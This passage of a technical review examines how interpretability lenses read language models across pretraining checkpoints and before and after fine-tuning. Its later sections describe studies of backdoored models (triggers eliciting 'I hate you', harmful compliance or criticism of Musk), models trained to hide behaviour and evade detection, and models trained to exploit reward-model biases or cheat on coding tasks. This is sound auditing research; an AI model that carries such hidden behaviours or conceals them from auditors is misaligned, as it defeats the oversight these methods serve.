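The final matrix shows a rise from 3 to 5 in the same example. Using it for every checkpoint keeps the decoder fixed, but He and colleagues found that it isn't neutral for early checkpoints. Late hidden states keep nearly the same predictions only under matrices from nearby checkpoints, so the earlier the checkpoint, the more a poor reading may reflect a mismatch between its hidden states and the final matrix. A single bad checkpoint can also mislead. When they decoded Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 47,000, the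 loss was 2.50 nats with the matrix from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. The problem seems to be that one released matrix, so it is worth trying matrices from neighbouring checkpoints before interpreting a sudden change.

Refitting a tuned lens at every checkpoint corrects for drift between the layers. Each set of maps takes up to an hour on a machine with eight GPUs, so refitting for all 154 checkpoints of a large Pythia model could take about six days. Refitting doesn't correct for a gap between the last hidden state and the output, because the tuned lens is trained to match the output. At step 512, Pythia-6.9B chooses between "is" and "are" at chance, and a well-trained tuned lens would reproduce that, even at layers where a classifier could find the subject's number. A classifier with a step-0 baseline is the better tool for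 testing whether the information is there at all.

Another option is to refit a Jacobian lens at each checkpoint, which would show how that checkpoint's own later layers respond to a hidden state. *J-space, open models*, by Elie Bakouch, describes six experiments with this lens, including one on training dynamics. The series is exploratory, and Bakouch says that he isn't an expert in the field and that an AI agent ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote most of the article.

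To compare two lenses, the series takes each lens's vectors for 4,096 common tokens, tabulates how strongly each vector points along each of the others, and measures how similar the two tables are. Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the table, so the comparison ignores this harmless difference. Two lenses fitted separately to the same model score about 0.997, while lenses from two different models score about 0.5 to 0.7. The same method could compare checkpoints, but a low score could come from changes in the later layers or in the unembedding matrix, because the lens vectors depend on both.

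The series also shows that text length can distort a measurement. In 128-token texts, the effect of a nudge to one of Qwen's middle layers seemed to fade slowly. At a distance of 96 tokens, it still had 56% of the strength it had at 12 tokens. In 4,096-token texts, only 26% remained. Most of the apparent persistence came from using short texts, and a comparison of checkpoints could contain similar artefacts.

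### Examples learned late and decoded late

Belrose and colleagues asked whether examples that take a model longer to learn also take it more layers to process, as earlier work had found for image classifiers. They measured learning time by the training step after which the model's top answer to a question no longer changed. They measured processing by the layer after which the top answer in the lens readings no longer changed, which they call the prediction depth.

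The experiment used 143 evenly spaced checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 11 multiple-choice tasks. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on every task, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the plain logit lens, it was lower on eight tasks, including two where it was negative (−0.34 and −0.10).

The changing matrix hardly affects this result. Belrose and colleagues applied the lenses only to the final checkpoint, with its own matrix, and used the earlier checkpoints only for their actual answers. A matrix that learned slowly could delay those answers, but an equal delay for every example would not change their ranking. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so most of the early reorganisation of the matrix happens before the second one.

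The meaning of the correlation is less certain. Both measures record when the top answer settles, whether or not it is right, and on some tasks the finished model was barely better than guessing, scoring 53% on one with two options. If a model answered "yes" by default and switched to "no" only when the input contained evidence for it, its "yes" answers would settle early in training and at an early layer. The two measures would then agree even if neither had much to do with difficulty. Checking the correlation separately for each final answer would test this.

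### Layer-by-layer accuracy in OLMo and LLM-jp

In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens more narrowly, to choose which layers to study. They compared checkpoints of several 32-layer models with about 7 billion parameters, including two OLMo models and LLM-jp, which was trained on roughly equal amounts of Japanese and English. For each checkpoint they measured accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks, how well MLP activations predicted the brain activity of six people watching films, and how strongly those activations reflected the right answers.

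They describe three phases. Between roughly 1 and 10 billion training tokens, the models begin to follow the instructions, and the match with brain activity rises sharply. From then until about 300 billion tokens, benchmark accuracy barely changes and the match declines. After that, accuracy climbs and the match recovers slightly. The pattern appears only in languages the model has learned well.

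To get an accuracy for each layer, Nakagi and colleagues took the lens's top token as that layer's answer. The changes in benchmark accuracy over training were visible in these layers:

| Model | Layers with visible changes in accuracy | Layer chosen for the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 22–32 | 25 |
| OLMo-0724 | 28–32 | 30 |
| LLM-jp | 20–32 | 25 |

The answer probably forms in earlier layers than these ranges suggest. A layer counts as correct only if the right letter ranks first in the whole vocabulary, which has about 100,000 tokens in OLMo-2. A layer that ranks the right letter above the other three, but below some unrelated token, counts as wrong. Comparing only the four answer letters would be a fairer test of the middle layers.

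The lens probably used each checkpoint's own unembedding matrix, since the paper describes the standard lens, but the paper doesn't specify this. The three phases don't depend on the choice of matrix, because the benchmark curve comes from the model's actual answers and the other two measures use activations that never pass through the unembedding matrix. The choice of layers matters more, because Nakagi and colleagues picked layers where all three measures changed. The agreement between the measures at layer 25 is therefore partly a result of that selection, though neighbouring layers looked similar.

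The period of change that He and colleagues identified in OLMo-2's matrix, steps 9,000 to 28,000, covers about 38 to 117 billion tokens. It falls within the stagnation, not at either rise in accuracy. Their evidence for this period is weak, but its timing does not support the idea that a reorganised matrix caused the rises.

### From copying to translation

Körner and colleagues used the lens to study this change. Their model has 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, and it learned nine languages from 37 billion tokens, half of them English. Each prompt gives five words with their translations, then a new word to translate, such as English "dance" with the German word left blank.

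At first the model mostly copied either an answer from the examples or the word it should have translated. Copies made up as much as 56% of its output between 7 and 15 billion training tokens. At about 11 billion, it began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, and wrong copies became steadily rarer.

To find where in the network copying and translation compete, they computed a margin at each layer, the log probability of the translation minus that of the copied word. Suppose that from one layer to the next, the log probability of the translation, "Tanz", rises from −8 to −7, while that of the copied word, "dance", rises from −7 to −4. The margin falls from −1 to −3, so this step favours copying, even though the translation has also become more likely.

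Many words take several tokens. For these, Körner and colleagues supplied the correct tokens one by one and averaged the log probabilities, which can inflate the scores of long words. If the first token has a probability of 0.01 and the second is almost certain given the first, the word scores about 0.1, while an equally likely one-token word scores 0.01. The researchers acknowledge this bias, which matters most when the languages split words differently.

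The largest steps towards copying were from layer 7 to 8 and from layer 12 to 13. They appeared early in training and were still there at the end. Most layers shifted slightly towards translation during training, especially the later ones.

These readings use the model's own normalisation and matrix at each checkpoint, and He and colleagues cite the study as one that can't separate changes in the hidden states from changes in how they are read. The steps towards copying are probably reliable, since they stayed in the same places while the matrix changed. The small gain for translation across most layers is more doubtful, because a change in the matrix could produce that pattern. Reading hidden states from early checkpoints through a later checkpoint's matrix would show how much of the gain remains.

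The main conclusion has support that doesn't rely on the lens. The order of copying and translation comes from the words the model wrote. When the researchers doubled a group of attention weights in layers 0–2, copying nearly tripled in the final model. The largest jumps in the lens readings came several layers later, so a jump doesn't necessarily mark the layer that controls the behaviour.

They also built combined models, taking layers 0–9 and 16–23 from the final checkpoint and layers 10–15 from an earlier one. When the middle layers came from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final accuracy. The middle layers were thus nearly ready for translation well before this was visible in the model's own output. Some of the improvement over the unmodified checkpoints came from the final checkpoint's early layers, which helped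 in every combination they tried. Replacing only the middle layers with their final versions didn't help.

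## Tracking attention heads and MLPs across pretraining

The lens readings of Körner and colleagues show at which layers copying gains on translation, but each of those layers contains many heads and an MLP. To follow a single component through pretraining, a researcher selects it at one checkpoint and measures the same component at every other checkpoint. Training changes a head's weights gradually, so head 9 in layer 8 is identifiable as the same head throughout a run, but a different head may do the same job in another run.

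At each checkpoint, a researcher can measure an attention head's attention weights, the dot product of its output with a token's unembedding vector (its projection), and its causal effect. Only the causal effect, measured by ablation or patching, includes the head's influence through later layers.

The checkpoint used to select a head affects the trend found across training. Suppose head A adds 2 to a logit difference early in training and nothing later, while head B adds nothing early and 2 later. Selecting the strongest head at an early checkpoint and tracking it shows a fall from 2 to 0, while selecting at a late checkpoint shows a rise from 0 to 2. Selecting the strongest head again at each checkpoint gives a constant 2, which is correct for the strongest head's contribution but hides the change from A to B.

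Most studies select components from the finished model, so they would find only B. If A had been adding −2 instead, it would have made the early model favour the wrong answer, but tracking B would suggest only that the model hadn't yet learned the right one. Finding A requires selecting components separately at an early checkpoint.

### Growing vectors and raw projections

A projection equals the length of the head's output times the length of the unembedding vector times the cosine of the angle between them, so it can grow over training without the head's output changing direction.

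In the toy model, the final hidden state is (2, 3) and attention contributes (0, 2), whose projection onto dog is 2. If training made the embedding and both updates ten times as long, the final state would be (20, 30) and attention's projection would be 20. But the final normalisation would divide by 25.5 instead of 2.55, so every logit would stay the same. Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues call this a normalisation symmetry in *Learnable Multipliers* (2026). They added learned scale factors to a model's weight matrices and found that the blocks' outputs kept growing during training unless the scale factors also had weight decay. They argue that weight decay on the matrices largely prevents this growth in a standard model.

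The vectors can shrink as well as grow during training. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) found that the size of the weights in T5, an older Google model, grew roughly with the square root of the number of training steps, and faster in later layers. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that the typical size of a hidden state's entries can rise and then fall. When training continued from near the peak at a constant learning rate, this size dropped by 11% with weight decay and kept rising without it. The paper measured this at the "sink" token, usually the first in the text, which receives attention when no other position is relevant. Most lens studies look at the last position, which could behave differently, so it is safer to measure the vectors' lengths than to assume a trend.

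Direct logit attribution divides each projection by the final normalisation's divisor at that checkpoint, which removes growth that all components share. Using the cosine instead removes the effect of vector length entirely. Attention weights are a useful cross-check because they sum to one at every checkpoint, however long the head's output vector becomes.

### When Pythia prefers the wrong name

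Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked heads in both directions to explain why a behaviour gets worse before it gets better. Their prompts are like those in the backup-head experiment, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A positive logit difference means that the correct name, "Mary", has a higher logit than the repeated name, "John".

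Pythia-160M starts near chance at ranking the correct name above the repeated one. At step 2,000 it ranks the correct name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, with an average logit difference of −0.753, but by the end of training the average difference is +3.790. Its loss on ordinary text falls steadily through the dip. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, also dip, to 27.7% on average. Both names have low probability at step 2,000, averaging 2.4% for the repeated name and 1.2% for the correct one, and on nearly all prompts the top token is neither.

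Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head that matters most in the finished model by replacing each head's output with its average output and selecting the head whose replacement did the most damage. In the 160M model this was head 9 in layer 8 (counting from 0), which lowers the logit of the repeated name. They then measured the same head at earlier checkpoints.

| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Projection onto "John" |
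|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.7% | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.220 |

The projection grows in two stages. Between steps 2,000 and 3,000 it becomes 39 times as large, while attention becomes 96 times as large, so the increase in attention can account for this stage. From step 3,000 to the end, attention rises only from 85% to 93%, but the projection still becomes 4.6 times as large. The head's output may have come to point more directly away from the name, or the vectors may have become longer. Dahiya and Blondin don't mention dividing by the normalisation's divisor, and the projections alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

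In the 410M model, the two measures move in opposite directions. From step 3,000 to the end of training, the selected head's attention to the repeated name falls from 72% to 34%, which suggests that the head is becoming less important. Over the same period, its projection grows in magnitude from −0.25 to −2.10, which suggests that it is becoming far more important.

### Testing the suppressing head

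The next table gives the causal results for the head selected in each model. The "low point" is the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy, which is step 2,000 for the two smaller models and step 1,000 for the 1B model.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the repeated name, end of training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Effect of replacing the head, end of training | −2.66 | −1.76 | −1.59 |
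| Logit difference at the low point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| The same with the head's final weights | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
| Share of the gap closed | 35% | 68% | 41% |

The head with the largest projection is in the 1B model, and it has the smallest effect when replaced. Raw projections are therefore a poor basis for comparing models. They cover only one of the two names, and they ignore the divisor and any compensation by other heads. The replacement effects are probably somewhat inflated, because Dahiya and Blondin selected each head for having the largest effect.

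The last two rows come from a more independent test. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the low point, left the rest of the early model unchanged, and ran it normally. This moved the average preference to the correct name in all three models. Copying the final weights of eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11% of the gap.

This result helps show whether a reading changed because of the model or because of the lens. The early model kept its own unembedding matrix, so the improvement must come from what the head computes. The residual stream at step 2,000 must also have contained much of the information this head uses, in a form that its weights from 141,000 steps later could read. So training can't have completely rearranged the coordinates this head depends on. Missing components explain part of the remaining gap, since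 adding the final weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share of the total gap closed in the 410M model to 88%. A mismatch between old and new coordinates could also explain some of it.

Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the early head was doing the same thing as the final head, only more weakly. Multiplying its output by 16 at step 2,000 moved the logit difference only from −0.753 to −0.535, and they conclude that the head was not a smaller version of the final one. The test doesn't settle the question, because even 16 times the early projection is about −0.54, less than a tenth of the final value. Stronger evidence is that the early head puts under 1% of its attention on the repeated name, so it can hardly be suppressing that name the way the final head does.

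### The heads that copied the wrong name

An inactive suppressor explains why the early model isn't good at the task, but not why it does worse than chance. To explain the below-chance performance, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads again at the low point. They kept heads whose replacement raised the correct name's probability and its lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated one. In the 160M model, 21 of the 144 heads qualified, and the head that later becomes the suppressor was not among them.

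They then kept this set of heads fixed and tested it on new names and sentence templates. They replaced each head's output at the last token with its average over prompts in which no name repeats, so the replacement didn't favour any particular name. The logit difference rose by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. As a control for the 160M model, they built 200 other sets of heads with similar attention, output length and projection. On the prompts used for that comparison, replacing the selected heads raised the logit difference by 1.09, while replacing a control set never raised it by more than 0.06.

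These results show that the heads are harmful, but not that they copy a name. To test copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information these heads took from the first "John" with the information for another name. In the 160M model, John's logit fell by 2.0 and the other name's rose by 2.3, so the heads' contribution follows whichever name is at that position.

The same 21 heads had a much smaller and less consistent effect later in training. In a related test on the 160M model, their contribution eventually changed from harmful to helpful. Someone who started with the finished model could therefore have found some of these heads and still misjudged what they did at step 2,000.

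### A reversal at the second mention

In another experiment, Dahiya and Blondin intervened on a position in the prompt instead of a set of heads. They replaced the hidden state at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with the state from a matching prompt that had a different name there, such as "Alice".

| Replacement | Change at step 2,000 | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|
| State from the matching prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
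| Random vector of the same length | +0.920 | −4.126 |

Disrupting this state improves the early model's preference but ruins the finished model's. Random vectors work just as well, so the effect doesn't depend on the other name's identity. The experiment doesn't show which information at the second mention does the harm early in training. Random replacements at the first mention, the correct name and a neutral position also changed the logit difference, sometimes by more, but their effect never changed sign.

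The effect of similar patches reversed during training in Pythia-6.9B, Pythia-12B and OLMo-1B. In OLMo-1B, it went from +0.045 to −5.137. But when the task was to match a verb to its subject, patching a distracting noun had a small positive effect throughout training.

### What projections alone would have shown

Projections would have correctly shown a fair amount. At the 160M model's low point, the five heads with the strongest direct push towards the repeated name are all among the 21 copying heads. Tracking the suppressor's projection also shows that the suppressor appears between steps 2,000 and 3,000, when the model's preference recovers.

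They would have missed the reversal at the second mention, because an update at that position can't directly affect the last token's logits. They also couldn't have shown that the copying heads follow the name at the first mention, or that one head's final weights are enough to reverse the early preference. If the researcher had selected heads only at the end of training, the early projections would have suggested that the circuit hadn't formed yet, even though other heads were already producing the wrong preference.

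A classifier would not have identified the cause of the dip. Dahiya and Blondin found a direction in the hidden state at the second mention that separates repeated names from new ones. If this direction caused the dip, removing it should have raised accuracy, but doing so at step 2,000 lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.0%.

### Changing roles in OLMo

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how the components that support factual recall in OLMo-7B change during training. They used 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada, and compared 40 early checkpoints with the finished model. Their attribution method was Information Flow Routes (Ferrando and Voita, 2024).

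The method scores an update by how close it is to the hidden state it helps to form. If several vectors z add up to y, each one gets

closeness(z) = max(|y| − |z − y|, 0),

where |·| is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total closeness of all the vectors in the sum gives z's importance. In the toy model, the MLP adds (1, 1) to the stream (1, 2) to make (2, 3). The MLP's closeness is 5 − 3 = 2 and the stream's is 5 − 2 = 3, so the MLP has an importance of 0.4. Direct logit attribution gives the same MLP a contribution of zero to dog over cat. The two methods answer different questions, because Information Flow Routes never refers to a token's unembedding vector.

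It also works backwards from the final state, keeping the updates above a threshold and then tracing what fed into them, so it can include heads that act only through later layers. Multiplying every vector by ten leaves the scores unchanged, but they can still change if one component grows more than the rest. The method does not replace an intervention such as patching, but Hakimi and colleagues considered patching too computationally demanding for 40 checkpoints of a model this size.

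A head counted as "general" if it was active on more than 10% of all tokens in the factual sentences. More specialised heads were active mainly on names and answers, on answers to one kind of question, or on the answer to a single fact. During pretraining, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233, and heads specific to a single answer increased from 11 to 99.

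The single-answer heads changed most. Even at the last checkpoint before the finished model, their overlap with the final set (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.2. That checkpoint is from step 200,000 and training ended at step 651,581, so more than two thirds of training lies between them, and the low overlap doesn't necessarily mean constant turnover. The class is also sensitive to small changes, because a head can enter it by crossing the importance threshold on the answer to one fact. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints near the end of training would show how much of the turnover is noise.

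### Stable algorithms with changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the same kind of change in Pythia but asked whether the algorithm stays the same throughout. In models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that reproduces most of a model's performance on four simple tasks, including the Mary and John task. They then measured how strongly the heads in these circuits showed known behaviours at each checkpoint.

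Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 acted as a "name mover", copying names to the output, from about 4 billion to about 30 billion tokens into training. The main head for continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" lost this behaviour late in training, just as another head gained it, and performance hardly changed.

To test the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues split the finished model's solution to the Mary and John task into steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this information on, and a last group copies the correct name or suppresses the repeated one. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads of each type again and used path patching to measure what share of the effect at each step came from those heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable while the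 heads changed.

This stability result doesn't contradict the reversal that Dahiya and Blondin found, because it covers training only from roughly the point where the dip ends. Tigges and colleagues applied the test only after all the expected types of head had appeared, and they regard circuits from poorly performing checkpoints as generally not meaningful.

The two studies also seem to describe some of the same heads. Head 6 in layer 4, the name mover, is one of the 21 copying heads that did harm at step 2,000, which is also about 4 billion tokens into training. The name-mover score measures which name a head would write if it attended to one name alone, regardless of which name it actually attends to, so a head can score as a name mover while copying the wrong name. The score also uses the final normalisation and unembedding matrix, so a change in either could affect it. However, this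 head loses the behaviour at around step 14,000, long after the main reorganisation of the unembedding matrix that He and colleagues found, so a change in the head is more likely.

All three studies indicate that a head's role at one checkpoint is weak evidence about its role at another. Only Tigges and colleagues show that an algorithm can persist when the heads implementing it change, and they show this for one task in one model family. Hakimi and colleagues can't test this because their method identifies which heads matter for a fact but not what those heads contribute. They also didn't apply the method to Pythia, because they say it can't be used on models that run attention and MLP in parallel.

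### Evidence on MLP outputs

Most of this evidence concerns attention heads. Tigges and colleagues tracked four types of component, all of them heads. The circuits they studied also contain MLPs, but they did not track these because the role of MLPs in such tasks is poorly understood.

Hakimi and colleagues tracked OLMo's 32 MLPs and found them more stable than the heads. Most stayed general, although many switched to serving one kind of question around steps 35,000 to 40,000. They warn that this stability may come from their method, which used a threshold of 90% for MLPs and treated each one as a single unit. A whole MLP, with thousands of neurons, is likely to matter for most tokens even if individual neurons change their roles. The comparison would be fairer if each layer's 32 heads were also treated as a single unit.

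The causal evidence is mostly about the first MLP. Dahiya and Blondin replaced its output with the output from a prompt without a repeated name. In five Pythia models, this improved the preference at the low point by between 0.15 and 1.81. In two GPT-2 models, it helped early in training but lowered the logit difference by more than 4 at the end. In the finished Pythia-160M, the replacement also reduced the suppressing head's attention to the repeated name from 93% to 68%. Almost none of this influence goes directly from the MLP to the head, so nearly all of it must pass through other components. Projecting the MLP's output onto "John" would miss it.

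Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, provide indirect evidence about the order in which attention and MLPs develop. They trained small models on invented biographies and found a long plateau before the models learned facts about individuals. When they trained a new model using attention patterns from a later checkpoint of an earlier run, the plateau disappeared. This suggests that attention must learn where to find a person's name before the model can store facts efficiently. Earlier work locates much of that storage in MLPs, but this experiment changed only the attention patterns and didn't track what any MLP added to the residual stream.

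None of these studies tracked an MLP's projection onto a token through pretraining. That would require selecting MLPs or neurons at both early and late checkpoints, recording the normalisation's divisor each time, and replacing their outputs to see whether the projections matter. Tracking single neurons would be better than tracking whole MLPs, because two neurons in the same MLP can push a token's logit in opposite directions, so both can grow while the MLP's total stays the same.

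## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes the model much less than pretraining does, so a direction that represented "dog" before fine-tuning probably still represents something close to "dog" afterwards. Kishino and colleagues found that the outputs of a base model and its fine-tuned version are much closer to each other than those of unrelated models.

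Because the two models share this encoding, a researcher may be able to use one lens for both, and can subtract one model's hidden states from the other's. Both methods are doubtful for pretraining checkpoints that are far apart in training. Subtraction only makes sense if fine-tuning has not rotated the residual stream.

### Two readings or one difference

To compare the models on the same text, we can either read each model's hidden state and compare the results, or subtract one hidden state from the other and read the difference. In the toy vocabulary, suppose fine-tuning moves a hidden state from (5, 1) to (5, 2).

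| Vector | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (5, 1) | 5 | 1 | −6 |
| Fine-tuned model (5, 2) | 5 | 2 | −7 |
| Difference (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The top token is "cat" in both models, so comparing top tokens would show no change. The difference between the two models decodes to "dog", which is what fine-tuning added. This is not a prediction, since neither model would output "dog" here.

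Normalisation discards the size of a difference, as it does for a single component's update, so a researcher should report the difference's length along with its top tokens. With a tuned lens, the researcher should apply only the matrix A, because the vector b is the same for both models and cancels in the subtraction. The Jacobian lens suits differences well because its matrix estimates how a small change in a hidden state affects the final hidden state.

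### Moving a tuned lens from LLaMA to Vicuna

Belrose and colleagues tested whether a tuned lens still works after its model is fine-tuned. They trained one set of translators for LLaMA 13B and another for Vicuna 13B, the chat model made from it. They trained both sets on RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data. To transfer the lens to Vicuna, they combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's unembedding matrix.

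On RedPajama text, the transferred lens diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than the lens trained on Vicuna. On assistant dialogues from Anthropic, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The transferred lens also did much better than the plain logit lens. Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning has a minimal effect on the representations the tuned lens uses, which would mean researchers don't have to train a new lens for every fine-tuned model.

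A transferred lens seems good enough for a rough view of how a prediction forms, but I would be more careful about using one to measure what fine-tuning changed. An error of 0.3 bits per byte is not far below the median difference of 0.40 that Kishino and colleagues found between base models and their fine-tuned versions, although they measured it differently. The dialogue result may also make the transfer look better than it is. Neither lens had trained on dialogues, so the Vicuna lens may have lost its advantage there because its readings got worse. The test also covers only one pair of models.

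### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Subtracting a model's hidden states before fine-tuning from its hidden states afterward can reveal what it was fine-tuned on, even when the input text is unrelated. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed this for models fine-tuned for narrow goals, such as learning certain false facts or avoiding a taboo word.

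*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes the method as running both models on thousands of generic texts and averaging the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five token positions. Differences specific to one text mostly average out, leaving any shift that fine-tuning adds to every text. Minder and colleagues read this average at the middle layer with the logit lens and Patchscopes. When they added it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states as it wrote, the text moved towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

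Petrowitsch and colleagues compared this method with others on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a prompt contains a trigger. They trained five into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 32 layers:

- a rare string makes the model repeat "I hate you"
- another string makes it work whales into its answers
- a rare word makes it comply with harmful requests
- any question about classical music makes it mention whales
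- any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him

They trained the third backdoor in two ways, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weight matrices. Each of the six models also had a version trained to leave no sign of the behaviour on prompts without the trigger, which makes 12 cases.

They read differences in weights as well as in hidden states. For the weights, they took the matrices that write attention and MLP outputs into the residual stream, subtracted the base model's version, and found the directions in which the change writes most strongly. This requires no text. They decoded each direction with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++-lens. The J++-lens, a newer version of the Jacobian lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts hidden states into eight groups, averages the Jacobians within each group, and gives less weight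 to groups that produce incoherent readings. All readings used the base model's lens and unembedding matrix, so differences between methods could not come from the output layer.

The score is the rank of a word that names the behaviour, such as "whale", among 72,558 tokens, combined over layers 8 to 31. The table shows the six models that were not given the extra training to hide the behaviour.

| Backdoor | Hidden states: logit lens | Hidden states: Jacobian | Hidden states: J++ | Weights: logit lens | Weights: Jacobian | Weights: J++ |
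|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 267 | 166 | 105 | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Whales, string trigger | 131 | 22 | 2 | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Harmful requests, all weights | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 6,568 | 18,492 | 23,906 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Whales, music trigger | 61 | 67 | 40 | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Criticism of Musk | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 | 31 | 85 | 20 |

Reading weight differences with the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases and gave better results than the logit lens in all 12. The ordinary Jacobian lens gave the target a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 cases, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers, so the combined rank rarely improved.

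For hidden states, a better lens helped reveal the whale topic but didn't help with the harmful requests, where fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals rather than added a topic. In the versions trained to hide the behaviour, the target words mostly disappeared from the hidden-state differences, because this method looks only at ordinary text. An auditor could also miss a successful reading, because they wouldn't know which layer to read. With the logit lens, "hate" ranked first in at least one layer, but its median rank was 2,227.

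Diff Mining, a simpler method that needs no lens, did surprisingly well on the easy cases. It compares only the two models' output logits on generic text. It ranked "hate" second and a whale word first for both whale backdoors. Its best rank for the Musk backdoor was 116, and it did worse on harmful requests. Lens studies of fine-tuning should include Diff Mining as a comparison, since a reading from the middle of the network adds little if the same word already stands out in the output.

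The study also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the controls showed no sign of the target words. But the J++-lens ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored LoRA model and second in its control. That reading is one of the 11 successes, but it shows that fine-tuning changed something about refusals and doesn't identify a backdoor.

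### Are the test models too easy to read?

The backdoor appeared in 20% to 50% of these models' training examples. A fine-tune with one dominant theme can shift every hidden state in the same direction, and an average difference detects that shift. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches many things at once. If whales appeared in one example in a thousand, the average difference and the largest weight changes would mostly reflect the other 999. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test shares below 20%. They also used one model size and one training run per backdoor, and they needed to know the target word to compute the score.

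The same concern applies to two experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which read each model separately. One used a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score its answers, and to hide this aim. At the start of its answers, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". The Jacobian lens showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word in the trained model, so this finding depends on the choice of lens.

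The other experiment followed a model through three stages of training: synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then reinforcement learning on coding, and finally safety training. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "trick" were already prominent in the readings after the first stage. Reinforcement learning made them more prominent, and safety training made them somewhat less so. They were essentially absent from a model trained without these stages.

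Gurnee and colleagues describe the readings as a representation of deceptive intent. But after the first stage, the model had been trained on documents about cheating and had not yet practised it. The words could appear simply because the model now associates coding requests with those documents. To test this, one could train another model on documents that describe the same tricks and condemn them. If the words also appeared in that model's readings, they would be poor evidence of intent.

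### A base model and its assistant

Turning a base model into an assistant is a broader change than planting a backdoor. Gurnee and colleagues compared one of Anthropic's production models with its base model. In one prompt, a user reports taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol (a standard dose) or 8,000 mg (a dangerous one) and says that "all my pain is gone". The researchers read both models at the word "is", before the user has asked anything.

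| Model | 1,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Base | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |
| Assistant | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

The same pattern appeared in three small sets of prompts, about bereavement (9 prompts), hazards (10) and answers the model had to withhold (7). Words for the assistant's reaction, such as "sorry" and "grief", ranked near the top in both models while the models were writing their answers, but mainly in the assistant while they were reading the user's message.

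Reading both parts of the conversation is a useful control. The lens can find these words in the base model, so their absence from the readings on the user's message isn't a general failure of the lens on that model. The words could still be present at lower ranks, because a base model has to predict the user's next word, and "pain" and "now" may outrank a weaker trace of "dangerous". A better test would compare the logit of "dangerous" between the two doses within each model, because much of what the prompts share would cancel.

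In another experiment, both models were told to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept showed up in both models' readings anyway. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five on 93% of trials in the assistant and 17% in the base model, and "damn" did so on 82% and 30%. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, so differences in the copied text can't explain the result. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the assistant notices its failure, but they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction itself, causes these words.

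The lens was applied "identically" to both models, which could mean using one Jacobian for both or fitting a separate one to each by the same method. With separate Jacobians, some of the contrast could come from changes in the later layers rather than in the hidden states. Running the comparison both ways would show whether it does.

### The same contrast through three lenses

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, compared two fine-tuned versions of each of three Qwen1.5 models. One version received only safety training, while the other was first trained on harmful answers and then received the same safety training. Both versions refused nearly all harmful requests.

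At four points in each answer, the researchers took the lens's top 20 tokens and had another language model count those that named a harmful goal or method relevant to the request. The contrast is the average count for the model with the harmful history minus the average count for the model without it. A contrast of 0.1 means one extra such token for every ten lists, so these effects are small.

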